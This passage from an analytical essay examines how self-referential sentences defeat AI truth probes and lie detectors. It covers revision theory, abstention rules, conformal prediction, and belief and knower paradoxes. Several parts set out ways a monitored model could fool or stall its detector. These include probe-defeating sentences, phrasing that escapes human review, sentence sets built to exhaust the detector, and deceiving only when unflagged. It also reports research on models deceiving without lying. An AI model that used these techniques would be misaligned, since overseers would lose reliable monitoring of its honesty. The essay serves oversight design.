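The last row shows that revision keeps the ordinary laws of logic even for sentences about the liar. The reports also depend on the facts where they should. In the answer about Riga, the sentence "Most sentences in this answer are false" cycles with period 2 but would settle on TRUE if Riga were in Lithuania.

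In *Revision Forever!*, Löwe argues for reporting these patterns directly. Logicians have proposed many versions of revision theory. Each condenses the sequences into a list of truths in its own way, and the lists differ. In the language of arithmetic, the lists are also even more complex than Kripke's grounded truths. Löwe therefore treats the sequences themselves as the analysis. Calling both the liar and the truth-teller "undefined" discards the fact that the liar has no stable label and the truth-teller has two.

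Periods are not limited to powers of two. Hsiung, in *Some Open Questions about Degrees of Paradoxes*, discusses a paradox due to Wen:

1. Sentence 2 is true and sentence 3 is not.
2. Sentence 1 is not true, or sentence 3 is true.
3. Sentences 1 and 2 are both true.

These sentences end up in a cycle of period 3 whatever the starting labels. Hsiung also constructs a set of three sentences that cycles with period 2 from some starting labels and period 3 from others.

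### Turning cycles into probabilities

A detector that must return a number could report how often a sentence comes out true. Leitgeb (2008), in *On the Probabilistic Convention T*, pioneered this idea. His convention is that a sentence and the claim that it is true must have the same probability:

Pr(A) = Pr("A is true")

The liar sentence must therefore have a probability of one half, by the same equation as for truth in degrees. This agrees with its revision sequence, in which it is true every other round.

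*Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2018) extended the method to sequences with limit stages. When a sentence's labels settle into a finite repeating pattern, the extended method can give the sentence a probability equal to the share of true labels in one cycle. In Wen's paradox, the labels for sentence 1 repeat false, true, true, so its probability is 2/3. Sentence 2 also gets 2/3, and sentence 3 gets 1/3.

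Some sentences of arithmetic have labels that never settle into a cycle during the finite rounds. One of them changes its label at rounds 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. After each run of true labels, the share of true labels so far is at least 2/3, and after each run of false ones it is at most 1/3, so the share never approaches a single number. Campbell-Moore and colleagues assign a probability anyway using an ultrafilter, a mathematical device that specifies which collections of finite samples count as "enough". Different ultrafilters can give different probabilities. A finite reply avoids this problem because its labels always end up in a cycle.

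An operator could easily misread these numbers. Campbell-Moore and colleagues say that they are not degrees of belief, though they suggest that a person's degrees of belief should perhaps be weighted averages of them. A probability of 2/3 for a sentence in Wen's paradox doesn't mean that the evidence supports it. The number also loses information about the pattern, since the liar and both sentences of the period-4 pair all get 1/2 despite their different patterns. The truth-teller gets 0 or 1, depending on the first guess.

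Feeding graded scores back into the evaluation would not be simpler. Under the rules for truth in degrees, a liar sentence that starts at 0.3 alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 forever. Vezerides and Kehagias cite work by Grim showing that other sets of sentences behave chaotically, and a detector might never find a period to report for those.

### How many rounds, and from where?

Repeated evaluation is usually cheap. The language model runs once, and the rounds after that involve only simple logic on a few sentences. But a model that wanted to waste the detector's time could write thirty sentences, starting with "This sentence is not true" and continuing with copies of:

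"Either this sentence is true or all the earlier ones are, but not both."

If every label starts as false, these sentences count upwards in binary, with one sentence for each digit. The full cycle takes 2³⁰ rounds, or about 1.07 billion. The thirtieth sentence stays false for more than 500 million rounds before it first changes, so a detector that stopped after a million would wrongly report that the sentence settles on FALSE. A safe detector would report "settles" only once a complete set of labels had repeated, and would otherwise report that it ran out of time.

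Choosing the first guess is a harder problem. A current probe's score on the truth-teller is arbitrary, so a detector that started only from that score would report "settles on TRUE" or "settles on FALSE" even though the verdict only reflects the starting score. Trying every first guess solves this, but twenty sentences already have more than a million possible combinations.

Even then, the results can obscure an answer that we could find by reasoning. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, gives an example equivalent to this:

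1. Sentence 2 is true.
2. Sentence 3 is false.
3. Sentence 1 is false and sentence 2 is true.

The only consistent solution is that the first two sentences are true and the third is false. If we start with those labels, repeated evaluation leaves them unchanged. From each of the other seven starts, the labels enter a cycle of period 3 and never reach the solution. Bae built 56 circular sets of sentences with exactly one consistent solution each. Repeated evaluation reached the same result from every start in only 15 of them. Kripke's procedure left the sentence in question without a value in all 56.

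Roy Cook raised a similar example as an objection to revision theory in 2002. Gupta and Belnap had already proposed a remedy: requiring sequences to go through every permitted combination of labels for unsettled sentences at the limit stages. In Bae's example, such a sequence eventually reaches the consistent solution and stays there. A detector could similarly search for sets of labels that stay the same after a round. If there is exactly one, it could report those labels along with the cycles, because "depends on the starting guess" would be a poor summary when only one answer is consistent.

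### When the report is itself the subject

The revenge problem returns with "This sentence is not stably true." If the sentence were stably true, it would be false, and a correct evaluation would not keep labelling it true. So it isn't stably true. But that is what the sentence states, so we seem to have proved it. Revision theory as described so far has a rule for "true" but none for "stably true". We could guess which sentences are stably true and revise that guess as well, but the guess about this sentence would flip forever, and we would need another notion of stability to describe that. Field's series of "determinately" operators grows in the same way.

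In a working detector, "stably true" could mean that the detector reports "settles on TRUE". The revenge sentence then becomes a statement about the detector's output, like the probe-defeating and probe-fulfilling statements. The final report doesn't exist while the evaluation is running, so the program needs a substitute. In the table, the substitute is the latest label, and "settles on TRUE" counts as outputting TRUE.

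| Statement | Report | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "This sentence is in English." | Settles on TRUE | Right |
| Liar | Cycles with period 2 | Accurate, without calling the liar untrue |
| Truth-teller | Depends on the starting guess | Accurate |
| Probe-defeating | Cycles with period 2 | Accurate about the rounds, but the statement is then true |
| Probe-fulfilling | Depends on the starting guess | Accurate about the rounds, but the statement is then false |
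| "The city of Tarvosk is in Poland." | Settles on the probe's verdict, probably FALSE | No better than the probe |

The word "settles" is too reassuring for the claim about Tarvosk. That claim isn't about truth, so each round copies the probe's verdict, and a mistaken verdict settles as firmly as a correct one.

The label for the probe-defeating statement, "The probe does not output TRUE for this sentence", flips during the evaluation because TRUE makes the statement false and FALSE makes it true. The detector therefore reports "Cycles with period 2". Since that report is not TRUE, the statement is true, as it was when the detector reported NEITHER. The report correctly describes what the program did, but an operator would be wrong to infer that the statement has no settled truth value. The liar sentence gets the same report, although no one can determine from a log whether it is true.

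Reporting "depends on the starting guess" likewise makes the probe-fulfilling statement false, although either TRUE or FALSE would have been right.

A designer might add a final round that uses the actual report. For the probe-defeating statement, the detector could then print "cycles with period 2" as its main verdict and "true, given this verdict" in a second field. Both would be correct as long as the statement is only about the main verdict. But a monitored model could write "No field of the detector's report labels this sentence true." If the second field labels that sentence true, the sentence is false, and if no field does, the sentence is true but the detector can't label it true.

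## The case for abstaining

Every answer tried so far makes a claim, either about the statement or about the detector's own evaluation, and some sentence can make that claim wrong or misleading. A detector that abstains makes no claim about the statement, so it can't be wrong about it. But a detector that always abstained would be useless, so we need a rule for when to abstain. The standard rules fail on statements about the detector's own output.

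### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1, a right one costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the likelier of TRUE and FALSE has probability p, giving that verdict has an expected cost of 1 − p. The detector should therefore answer only if 1 − p is at most c, which means

p ≥ 1 − c

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces the rule to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. If c is 0.2, the detector outputs TRUE when the statement's probability of being true is above 0.8, outputs FALSE when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. If c is 0.5 or more, the expected penalty for guessing is never higher than the penalty for abstaining.

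Suppose the detector gives the probe-defeating statement D, "The probe does not output TRUE for this sentence," a probability of 0.94, and 94% of the statements given this probability are true. With c = 0.1, the detector should answer TRUE, for an expected loss of 0.06. But the actual loss is 1, because that output makes D false. Answering FALSE would also give a loss of 1, while abstaining would give a loss of 0.1.

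Chow's rule fails here because it assumes that the truth of a statement doesn't depend on the detector's answer. We can repair it by using the chance that the statement is true if the detector outputs TRUE and the chance that it is false if the detector outputs FALSE. The detector gives the verdict with the higher chance of being right if that chance is at least 1 − c, and otherwise abstains.

| Statement | Chance that TRUE would be right | Chance that FALSE would be right | Best output if c = 0.1 |
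|---|---|---|---|
| "The backup ran last night." | 0.94 | 0.06 | TRUE |
| Probe-defeating | 0 | 0 | Abstain |
| Probe-fulfilling | 1 | 1 | TRUE or FALSE |
| "Either the backup ran last night, or the probe does not output TRUE for this sentence." | 0.94 | 0 | TRUE |

For an ordinary statement, the two chances add up to 1, so Chow needed only one of them. An ordinary probe can't give both chances for D because it computes a single score and can't represent what would happen under each output.

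### Conformal prediction

Chow's rule also needs real probabilities, and a probe's raw score isn't one. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by setting a threshold on held-out data, as *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes:

1. Set aside n labelled statements that played no part in training.
2. Measure how badly the correct label fits each one. For a truth probe, this "misfit" can be 1 minus the score if the statement is true, and the score itself if it is false.
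3. Sort the misfits from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the designer will accept.
4. For a new statement, keep each label whose misfit is at most q.

With 19 held-out statements and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest misfit. Suppose it is 0.35. A new statement that scores 0.94 has a misfit of 0.06 for TRUE and 0.94 for FALSE, so only TRUE remains. A statement that scores 0.5 has a misfit of 0.5 for both labels, so neither remains. If the threshold were 0.6, both would remain.

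The resulting set contains the right label with probability at least 1 − α, however good or bad the probe is. The guarantee requires the held-out and new statements to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. In practice, the new statements have to come from the same kind of source as the held-out ones. The guarantee holds on average, not for each statement (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024).

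A detector can give a verdict when the set has exactly one label and abstain otherwise. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* combines this method with a three-class probe. But the error rate of the verdicts can be much higher than α. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sets miss the right label, 400 sets contain both labels, and none are empty. A set with both labels always includes the right one, so all 100 errors are among the 600 verdicts, for an error rate of about 17%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used incorrect formulas for this rate.

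They also take a set with both labels to indicate an ambiguous example and an empty set to indicate a novel one. This distinction would be useful to an operator, but it doesn't work with a single probe score. In the example above, the same score of 0.5 produced an empty set at one threshold and both labels at another. A bizarre sentence that scored 0.99 would get the single label TRUE. To detect novelty, the misfit would have to measure how far a statement is from the training examples of each class.

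D has no fixed label for the method to cover. If the method outputs a set with a single label, that label is always wrong. Of the four possible sets, only the set with both labels contains the right label.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies a similar problem in populations that react to a predictor, such as borrowers whose finances change because a bank's model approved their loans. L measures how strongly the data shift when the predictor changes. The method needs about 4 times as much data at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. When L is 1 or more, a procedure that ever rules out a label cannot guarantee the promised coverage in every such population. This is only an analogy for D, which is a single sentence rather than a population, but the safe output for D is also the set of all labels.

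### What should trigger an abstention?

Abstaining on low scores works reasonably well for ordinary questions. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), the 70% of answers that a probe ranked highest were right 92.6% of the time, compared with 88.4% for a ranking by surface features alone.

A detector shouldn't rely on a low score to decide when to abstain on self-referential sentences. Jansma's toy probe gave such sentences erratic scores, so a detector that relied on the score could answer D confidently and abstain on a harmless sentence. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to abstain: it can't separate the classes in the region around an example, or the example is too unlike its training data. Neither describes D, which would still have no correct verdict if the detector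 had a sharper boundary or more training data.

The simplest alternative is a filter that stops any sentence with words like "true", "false" or "probe". Hendrickx and colleagues note that a filter in front of a classifier works with any classifier and makes it clear why there was no prediction. A word filter stops too much, however, including "'Paris is in France' is true" and "The probe gives a verdict on this sentence." It also misses sentences that depend on the verdict without mentioning it. Suppose an operator sends every sentence to a human reviewer unless the detector outputs TRUE, and a model writes:

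"A person will review this sentence."

If the detector outputs TRUE, nobody reviews the sentence, so it is false. If the detector outputs FALSE or abstains, somebody reviews it, so it is true. The sentence is therefore probe-defeating, although it doesn't mention truth or a detector. To catch it, the filter would need information about what the operator does after each verdict.

A check for groundedness is more precise. The detector runs Kripke's marking procedure on the reply and abstains on every sentence that never gets a mark. It therefore abstains on the liar and the truth-teller but still scores "'Paris is in France' is true". The check can fail if the probe gets a fact wrong, or if the program misidentifies what "that claim" or "my earlier answer" refers to. D is grounded, but the fact that settles it doesn't exist yet when the check runs, so the check isn't suited to D either.

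D needs a test based on the repaired version of Chow's rule. A program checks whether the sentence would be true if the detector output TRUE, and whether it would be false if the detector output FALSE. If neither verdict would be right, the detector abstains. This "what-if test" gives the correct result for all eight kinds of statement about the probe's output, from "The probe gives a verdict on this sentence" to D. But the program has to identify that a sentence depends on the output, and it could miss this for "A person will review this sentence".

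A check for unfamiliar input might catch cases that nobody foresaw. It compares a sentence's activations with those of the training statements and rejects the sentence if they are too far apart. Many self-referential sentences would fail this check, but so might "This sentence is in English" and true statements with typing errors. One drawback of adding self-referential sentences to the training data is that D would become familiar and pass the check.

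The claim about the invented city of Tarvosk could pass all these checks, because "The city of Tarvosk is in Poland" looks just like a training statement. A detector could ask the language model whether such a city exists. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested this kind of question with more than 60,000 invented terms and names, made by recombining parts of real ones. Six widely used models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what the name meant. Asking directly about existence seems to help, but the models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on real ones.

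### Can a language model decide when to abstain?

Some lie detectors use a language model as a judge, and a designer could tell the model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave models such instructions for 4,326 factual questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, which is equivalent to Chow's rule with c = 1 − t. Four leading models of 2025 abstained more as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this failure to abstain to benchmarks that count an abstention as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the best strategy.

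Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that they barely responded to the threshold t. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. A detector that abstains often may therefore just be responding to the wording of its instructions.

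A threshold outside the model gives more control, but its performance depends on the data. Moon had the models estimate whether their own answers were correct, then calibrated a threshold for those estimates on one set of trivia questions. On another set, at t = 0.75, the method scored worse than always abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trained a separate selector to decide whether to show a model's answer. The selector let through more answers at a lower error rate on one dataset, but the results don't establish that the method is reliable across datasets. One would expect these failures when calibration data and new data aren't exchangeable.

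Training can make a model better or worse at deciding when to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, and that larger models were no better than smaller ones. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to prefer a right answer to an abstention, and an abstention to an error. On competition mathematics, its error rate fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Simpler training methods sometimes produced models that always abstained.

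A probe might also detect a reason to abstain that the model doesn't express. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain openly when it isn't. But an unsolvable mathematics problem is very different from D, so a probe trained on such problems might not recognise D.

Self-reference also distorts a sensible way of scoring abstentions. *I-CALM* (2026) forces a model to guess after each abstention, to check whether it abstained on questions it would have got wrong. If the forced guess counts as the detector's output, every guess about D is wrong, so abstaining on D always looks justified, while every guess about the probe-fulfilling statement, "The probe outputs TRUE for this sentence", is right, so abstaining on it always looks unnecessary. Neither result measures how well the detector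 judges its own knowledge.

### A detector for the detector

When a detector abstains on D, a second detector could read the log and give a verdict. A designer could extend this into a series, like Tarski's levels of language. A level 1 detector judges statements that aren't about detectors, a level 2 detector judges statements about level 1's outputs, and so on.

A statement's wording doesn't always show its level. "Every verdict on reply 12 was right" could belong to level 2 or level 9, depending on what reply 12 contains. If reply 12 says that every verdict on this statement was right, no assignment of levels works, as in Kripke's example of Nixon and Dean.

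Each level also has its own probe-defeating statement, which the next level can judge. But one sentence defeats them all:

"No detector at any level certifies this sentence."

Suppose a model writes "No detector at any level certifies this sentence", where "certifies" means "outputs TRUE for". If any detector certifies the sentence, it is false and that detector is wrong. If none does, the sentence is true, so a detector that outputs FALSE is wrong. The detectors can all avoid error only by abstaining, which leaves a true sentence that none of them can certify. Adding a level doesn't help, because "any level" includes the new one. An operator can't stop a model from writing such a sentence in English, though Tarski could exclude it from a formal language.

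A human reviewer can still call the sentence true, since the reviewer isn't a detector. But a reviewer who has to fill in the final log entry can't correctly enter TRUE for the sentence "The final entry in the log for this sentence is not TRUE". This reviewer is in the same position as the teacher who had to mark every card true or false, except that the reviewer may be allowed to leave the entry blank.

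### Giving a reason

An operator who sees only "no verdict" can't tell whether the statement was a paradox or an obscure fact. Similarly, the models that Arora and colleagues trained answered "I don't know" whether they had run short of time, couldn't recall a technique or had found a mistake in their reasoning. A detector could avoid this ambiguity by printing a code for the check that prevented a verdict.

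| Code | What happened | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The score was too close to the threshold | Look for more evidence |
| Unfamiliar input | The activations were far from the training examples | Try another detector |
| Name not confirmed | The model did not confirm that something in the statement exists | Look up the name |
| No mark | Kripke's procedure ended without giving a value | Check the facts it started from |
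| No right verdict | The what-if test found that TRUE and FALSE would both be wrong | Read the log |

A reason for abstaining can amount to a verdict on the sentence, which can be wrong in ways that an abstention can't. Suppose the fourth code were "ungrounded", and the detector logged it for the sentence "This sentence gets the code 'ungrounded'." The log entry would make the sentence true and therefore grounded, so the code would be wrong. "Ungrounded" has the same weakness as the verdict NEITHER, because both classify the sentence. "No mark" avoids this mistake because it records only how the procedure ended.

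The code "no right verdict" doesn't by itself show whether a sentence is true. The detector gives this code to D and to Jansma's "evaluates to FALSE" sentence, although abstaining makes D true and Jansma's sentence false. To find the truth value, the operator also needs the sentence's wording and the log.

Operators can also learn from experience to treat a code as a verdict. If 95% of the statements marked "name not confirmed" turn out to be false, they will reasonably start to read that code as FALSE. Careful wording can't prevent this. The designer could measure how often the statements under each code are true and publish the figures, but the detector would then in effect be giving probabilities.

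### The costs, and the six statements

Abstaining moves work from the detector to people. If a detector reads 10,000 statements a day and abstains on 5% of them, reviewers get 500 statements. At two minutes each, that is about 17 hours of work, and each extra trigger for abstaining adds more. Higher accuracy often comes with more abstentions. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) had models try separately to verify and to refute each claim. The accuracy measure rose by about 6 percentage points, but the models judged fewer claims. A monitored model that benefits from avoiding a verdict also has an incentive to phrase its claims so that the detector abstains.

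The table assumes that the detector gets the ordinary facts right, uses all the checks except the word filter, and recognises statements about its own output.

| Statement | Output | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "This sentence is in English." | TRUE | Right, unless the check for unfamiliar input stops it |
| Liar | Abstains: no mark | No error, and no claim about the liar's status |
| Truth-teller | Abstains: no mark | No error, and no arbitrary choice |
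| Probe-defeating | Abstains: no right verdict | No error, and the statement is then true |
| Probe-fulfilling | TRUE or FALSE | Right either way |
| "The city of Tarvosk is in Poland." | Abstains: name not confirmed | No error, but looking up the name might justify FALSE |

Abstaining on the probe-fulfilling statement would not be a mistake, but it would give the operator an unnecessary review to do. The designer can save that work by choosing one of the two verdicts in advance, as long as the operator understands that a TRUE for this statement reflects that choice and isn't evidence that the model is honest.

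## Whether the detector reports truth, belief or deceit

When a detector prints TRUE next to a model's statement, an operator could take it to mean that the statement is true, that the model believes it, or that the model is being honest. A statement can meet some of these conditions and not others. The table shows three replies to the question "Did the backup run last night?"

| Situation | Reply | True? | Believed? | Meant to deceive? |
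|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backup failed, but a faulty log told the model that it ran | "The backup ran." | No | Yes | No |
| The backup ran, but a faulty log told the model that it failed, and the model wants to hide this | "The backup ran." | Yes | No | Yes |
| The backup failed, and the model knows it and wants to hide this | "The backup ran perfectly on Monday." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers usually train truth probes on statements labeled true or false, interpret the scores as measures of belief, and hope to use them to catch deceit, but each step needs its own evidence.

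### From truth to belief

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier kind of truth probe on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. The probe was 81–83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37–41% accurate on negated facts. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to just 53–60%. Marks and Tegmark got much better results on negation, so this particular failure is avoidable.

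Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection is harder to avoid, because training labels have to be uncontroversial, and almost every uncontroversial truth is also commonly believed and easy to verify online. A probe that detected whether a statement is true and easy to verify online, rather than just whether it is true, would therefore pass the usual tests.

Even an accurate probe may not measure the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who makes excellent predictions by reversing the stock tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them and keeps buying stocks based on his own bad forecasts. A probe could similarly extract the truth from a model's activations in a way the model itself never does.

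Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, later proposed four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and gives the same result when we reword a sentence.
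- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing text.

To test whether the model uses a representation of truth, we could alter the activations so that it represents "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, then ask it what to take out in the rain. If its answer changes from an umbrella to a newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

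We can't test a detector's accuracy on the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", because there is no agreed answer. We could still test whether the model's apparent belief stays the same when the sentence is reworded and whether it affects what the model writes next, but a score on the liar sentence alone doesn't show either.

### Deceiving without lying

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) uses the example of a court case in which an examiner asked a Mr. Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account.

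Berger tested whether models could deceive without lying. For each of 97 questions, the models chose between an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that wasn't false. When told to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma-2-9b picked the misleading answer 74 times, Llama-3.1-8b 67 times and Mistral-7b only 22 times.

Berger then ran all three answers to each question through the models and recorded how often truth probes classified them as false. Some probes had been trained on single statements, others on statements that followed a question.

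| Model | Probe's training data | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Single statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral | Single statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma | Single statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |

The misleading answers were true, so a perfect truth probe would classify none of them as false. Part of the dialogue probes' advantage in detecting deceit therefore came from being worse at detecting truth. They may have learned to recognise replies that don't properly answer the question. One misleading answer to a question about what a hippopotamus eats was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey.

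The experiment doesn't show that the probes detect an intention to deceive, because the models were following instructions in the first part and in the second they only processed answers that Berger supplied. Berger suggests looking instead for a model's representation of what its listener believes. A detector could then flag any statement that the model represents as likely to give the listener a false belief, even if the statement is true.

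### How the impossibility argument changes

A truth probe that must answer TRUE or FALSE is always wrong about "The probe does not output TRUE for this sentence." A belief probe has no such problem. Suppose it outputs BELIEVED or NOT BELIEVED, and the model writes:

"The probe does not output BELIEVED for this sentence."

If the model believes this sentence, the probe should output BELIEVED. That output makes the sentence false, so the model is mistaken, but the probe is still right because it reported only that the model believes the sentence. If the model doesn't believe the sentence, the probe should output NOT BELIEVED, and the sentence is true.

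The problem returns if the model sees the output and changes its belief in response. When it reads BELIEVED, it realises the sentence is false and stops believing it. When it reads NOT BELIEVED, it realises the sentence is true and starts believing it. Neither output correctly describes what the model believes after reading it.

A designer can solve this by attaching a time to the report, such as "believed at the full stop, before the model saw this output". The report then stays correct even if the model's belief later changes. A model that could predict the detector's output would cause the same problem without seeing it. However, the experiments that Singh and colleagues re-examined give little reason to think that current models have the access to their own activations that such a prediction would need.

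Showing a model the detector's report can also make the report true. Suppose a model has no belief about whether the backup ran. If it reads that it believes the backup ran, it may infer that it saw a log earlier and start to believe it. A report that it doesn't believe this would give it no reason to change. Either report would turn out to be right, but the operator would learn nothing from it about the backup. Recording the report before the model can see it is therefore safer.

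A deceit detector can face the same difficulty without any self-referential sentence. A model might deceive exactly when it expects the detector not to flag its reply. If it predicts the detector perfectly, the detector flags all of its honest replies and none of its deceptive ones, and so is always wrong. Keeping the detector unpredictable to the model would prevent this.

### "This model does not believe this sentence"

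Sentences can also be about the model's beliefs instead of the probe's output. Let B be "This model does not believe this sentence." B is false if the model believes it and true if the model doesn't. The model therefore either has a false belief or fails to believe a true sentence. Neither case is contradictory, so B has an ordinary truth value.

B also shows why the choice between truth and belief matters. Suppose a probe prints TRUE for whatever the model believes and FALSE for everything else. Its output is always correct as a report of belief, but for B it is always wrong as a report of truth, because the probe prints TRUE for B exactly when B is false.

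B becomes paradoxical for a thinker who is perfectly rational and knows its own mind. Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, imagines an agent called Alpha who always knows whether it believes a certain sentence: "Alpha does not believe that this sentence is true." He assumes three principles:

1. Alpha should not believe both a claim and its negation.
2. Alpha should believe whatever its evidence makes certain.
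3. An agent that has been rational so far can always continue to be rational.

If Alpha doesn't believe that the sentence is true, it knows this, so its evidence makes the sentence certain and Alpha should believe it. If Alpha does believe the sentence, it knows that too, so its evidence makes the sentence certainly false, and Alpha should give up that belief and believe the negation. Alpha breaks a rule in either case, which contradicts the third principle.

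Earl Conee would reject the second principle. He argued that evidence doesn't require a belief if forming the belief would destroy the evidence, so Alpha may refrain from believing the sentence. Caie replies with a version that doesn't need the second principle. Let P be the claim that Alpha does not believe P. If Alpha doesn't believe P, its self-knowledge makes it believe that it doesn't. But that belief is P, so Alpha believes P after all. Alpha must therefore believe P. Its self-knowledge then makes it also believe that it believes P, which contradicts P.

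One could answer that Alpha was built to have inconsistent beliefs, which is bad luck rather than a fault in its reasoning. This seems a reasonable reply for a machine, since its designer could give it less self-knowledge. Roy Sorensen and others instead argue that no rational agent can accept that a sentence is true exactly when the agent doesn't believe it. Caie calls this "ostrich rationality" because it can require an agent to ignore good evidence.

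Caie proposes that anyone who gives up classical logic because of the liar sentence should also give it up for some claims about what an agent believes. If the liar sentence has no determinate truth value, it should also be indeterminate whether a rational agent believes it. A belief probe for such an agent would need a third output for indeterminate belief. Current models don't have Alpha's self-knowledge, so there is little reason to add one for them.

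Tyler Burge instead extended his treatment of the liar to belief. On his view, "true" applies at different levels in different contexts, and a thought can't evaluate itself, so we can evaluate Alpha's thought only from a higher level, where "true" has a different meaning. Critics dispute that a thought can't evaluate itself. *The paradox of belief instability and a revision theory of belief* (Lee, 1998) applies the revision approach to belief. That approach fits the model that keeps reading reports about its own beliefs, since its belief flips after every report.

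### The knower paradox

Replacing "believe" with "know" in B gives "This model does not know this sentence." The new sentence leads to the same contradiction as "This sentence is not known by anyone." We can prove that the model doesn't know the new sentence, but a model that follows the proof then does know it.

This is the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague discussed in 1960. It assumes only that whatever we know is true and that following a valid proof gives us knowledge, so it needs no assumption about the model's self-knowledge.

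The proof fails for belief because beliefs can be false. *Two paradoxes of belief* (Oxford University Press, 2017) repairs it with an ideal believer who believes everything provable and everything that follows from its beliefs, and who is never wrong when it thinks it doesn't believe something. Let B be the sentence "the ideal believer doesn't believe B". If the ideal believer believed B, it would believe that it doesn't believe B, and it would be right. So it doesn't believe B. But we have just proved this, so the ideal believer believes it and therefore believes B, which is a contradiction. Some of these puzzles go back to the medieval logician Jean Buridan.

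The difference between knowledge and belief matters because researchers sometimes describe probes as revealing a model's "latent knowledge". Suppose a probe outputs KNOWN or NOT KNOWN, and is tested on the sentence "The probe does not output KNOWN for this sentence." If it outputs KNOWN, the sentence is false, and the probe is wrong because a model can't know something false. NOT KNOWN can be right, but it becomes wrong if the model reads the output and works out that the sentence is true. A belief probe could be right with either output, depending on the model, because a model can believe a false sentence.

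### When saying or believing makes it so

"This model believes this sentence" is true if the model believes it and false if it doesn't. A probe that printed TRUE for everything the model believes would always be right about this sentence, whether its output is read as a report of truth or of belief. But a TRUE would be no evidence that the model had discovered anything, because believing the sentence makes it true. Some philosophers deny that such a belief has any content.

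Saying something can also make it true. "I am replying in English" becomes true as the model writes it, and "I promise to check the log" normally makes the promise it describes. Whether a prediction such as "I will not answer that question" is true depends on what the model writes next. A truth probe that reads the activations at the full stop may have no evidence except the model's plan. If the model planned to refuse but then answered, the statement was false but wasn't a lie. If it planned to answer, the statement was a lie even if something later stopped it from answering.

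### What models say about themselves

Most of a model's statements about itself aren't paradoxical, but many are hard to check. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) applied truth classifiers to one of the hardest, a model's denial that it is conscious. Nobody can supply the correct label, so they asked whether the model believes its denial.

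They trained classifiers on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. To separate belief from output, they also told the models to answer every question "Yes" or every question "No". They added questions about dangerous knowledge that models probably have but may have learned to deny having, such as how to make illegal drugs.

On 51 general questions about consciousness, Qwen3-32B gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.97 for humans and 0.12 for itself. A logistic regression classifier gave 0.98 and 0.07, so there was no sign from it that the model was hiding a belief in its own consciousness. Llama and GPT-OSS models produced similar results.

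This is convincing only if the classifier would have detected a lie. When Kaiser and Enderby ordered Qwen to answer "Yes", its output rose to about 1, but the logistic regression score for Qwen's own consciousness stayed below 0.25. The classifier also gave scores near 1 when Qwen denied knowing about fraud and hacking, topics that weren't in the training data. A difference-of-means classifier did much worse. Its score rose from about 0.15 to 0.79 when Qwen was ordered to answer "Yes", so it was largely following the output. Marks and Tegmark, by contrast, preferred difference-of-means to logistic regression.

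A classifier that detects only whether a statement is commonly made about language models could give the same scores, because ordinary text often says that these models aren't conscious. The forced-answer tests don't rule this out, because ordering the model to say "Yes" doesn't change what people commonly say.

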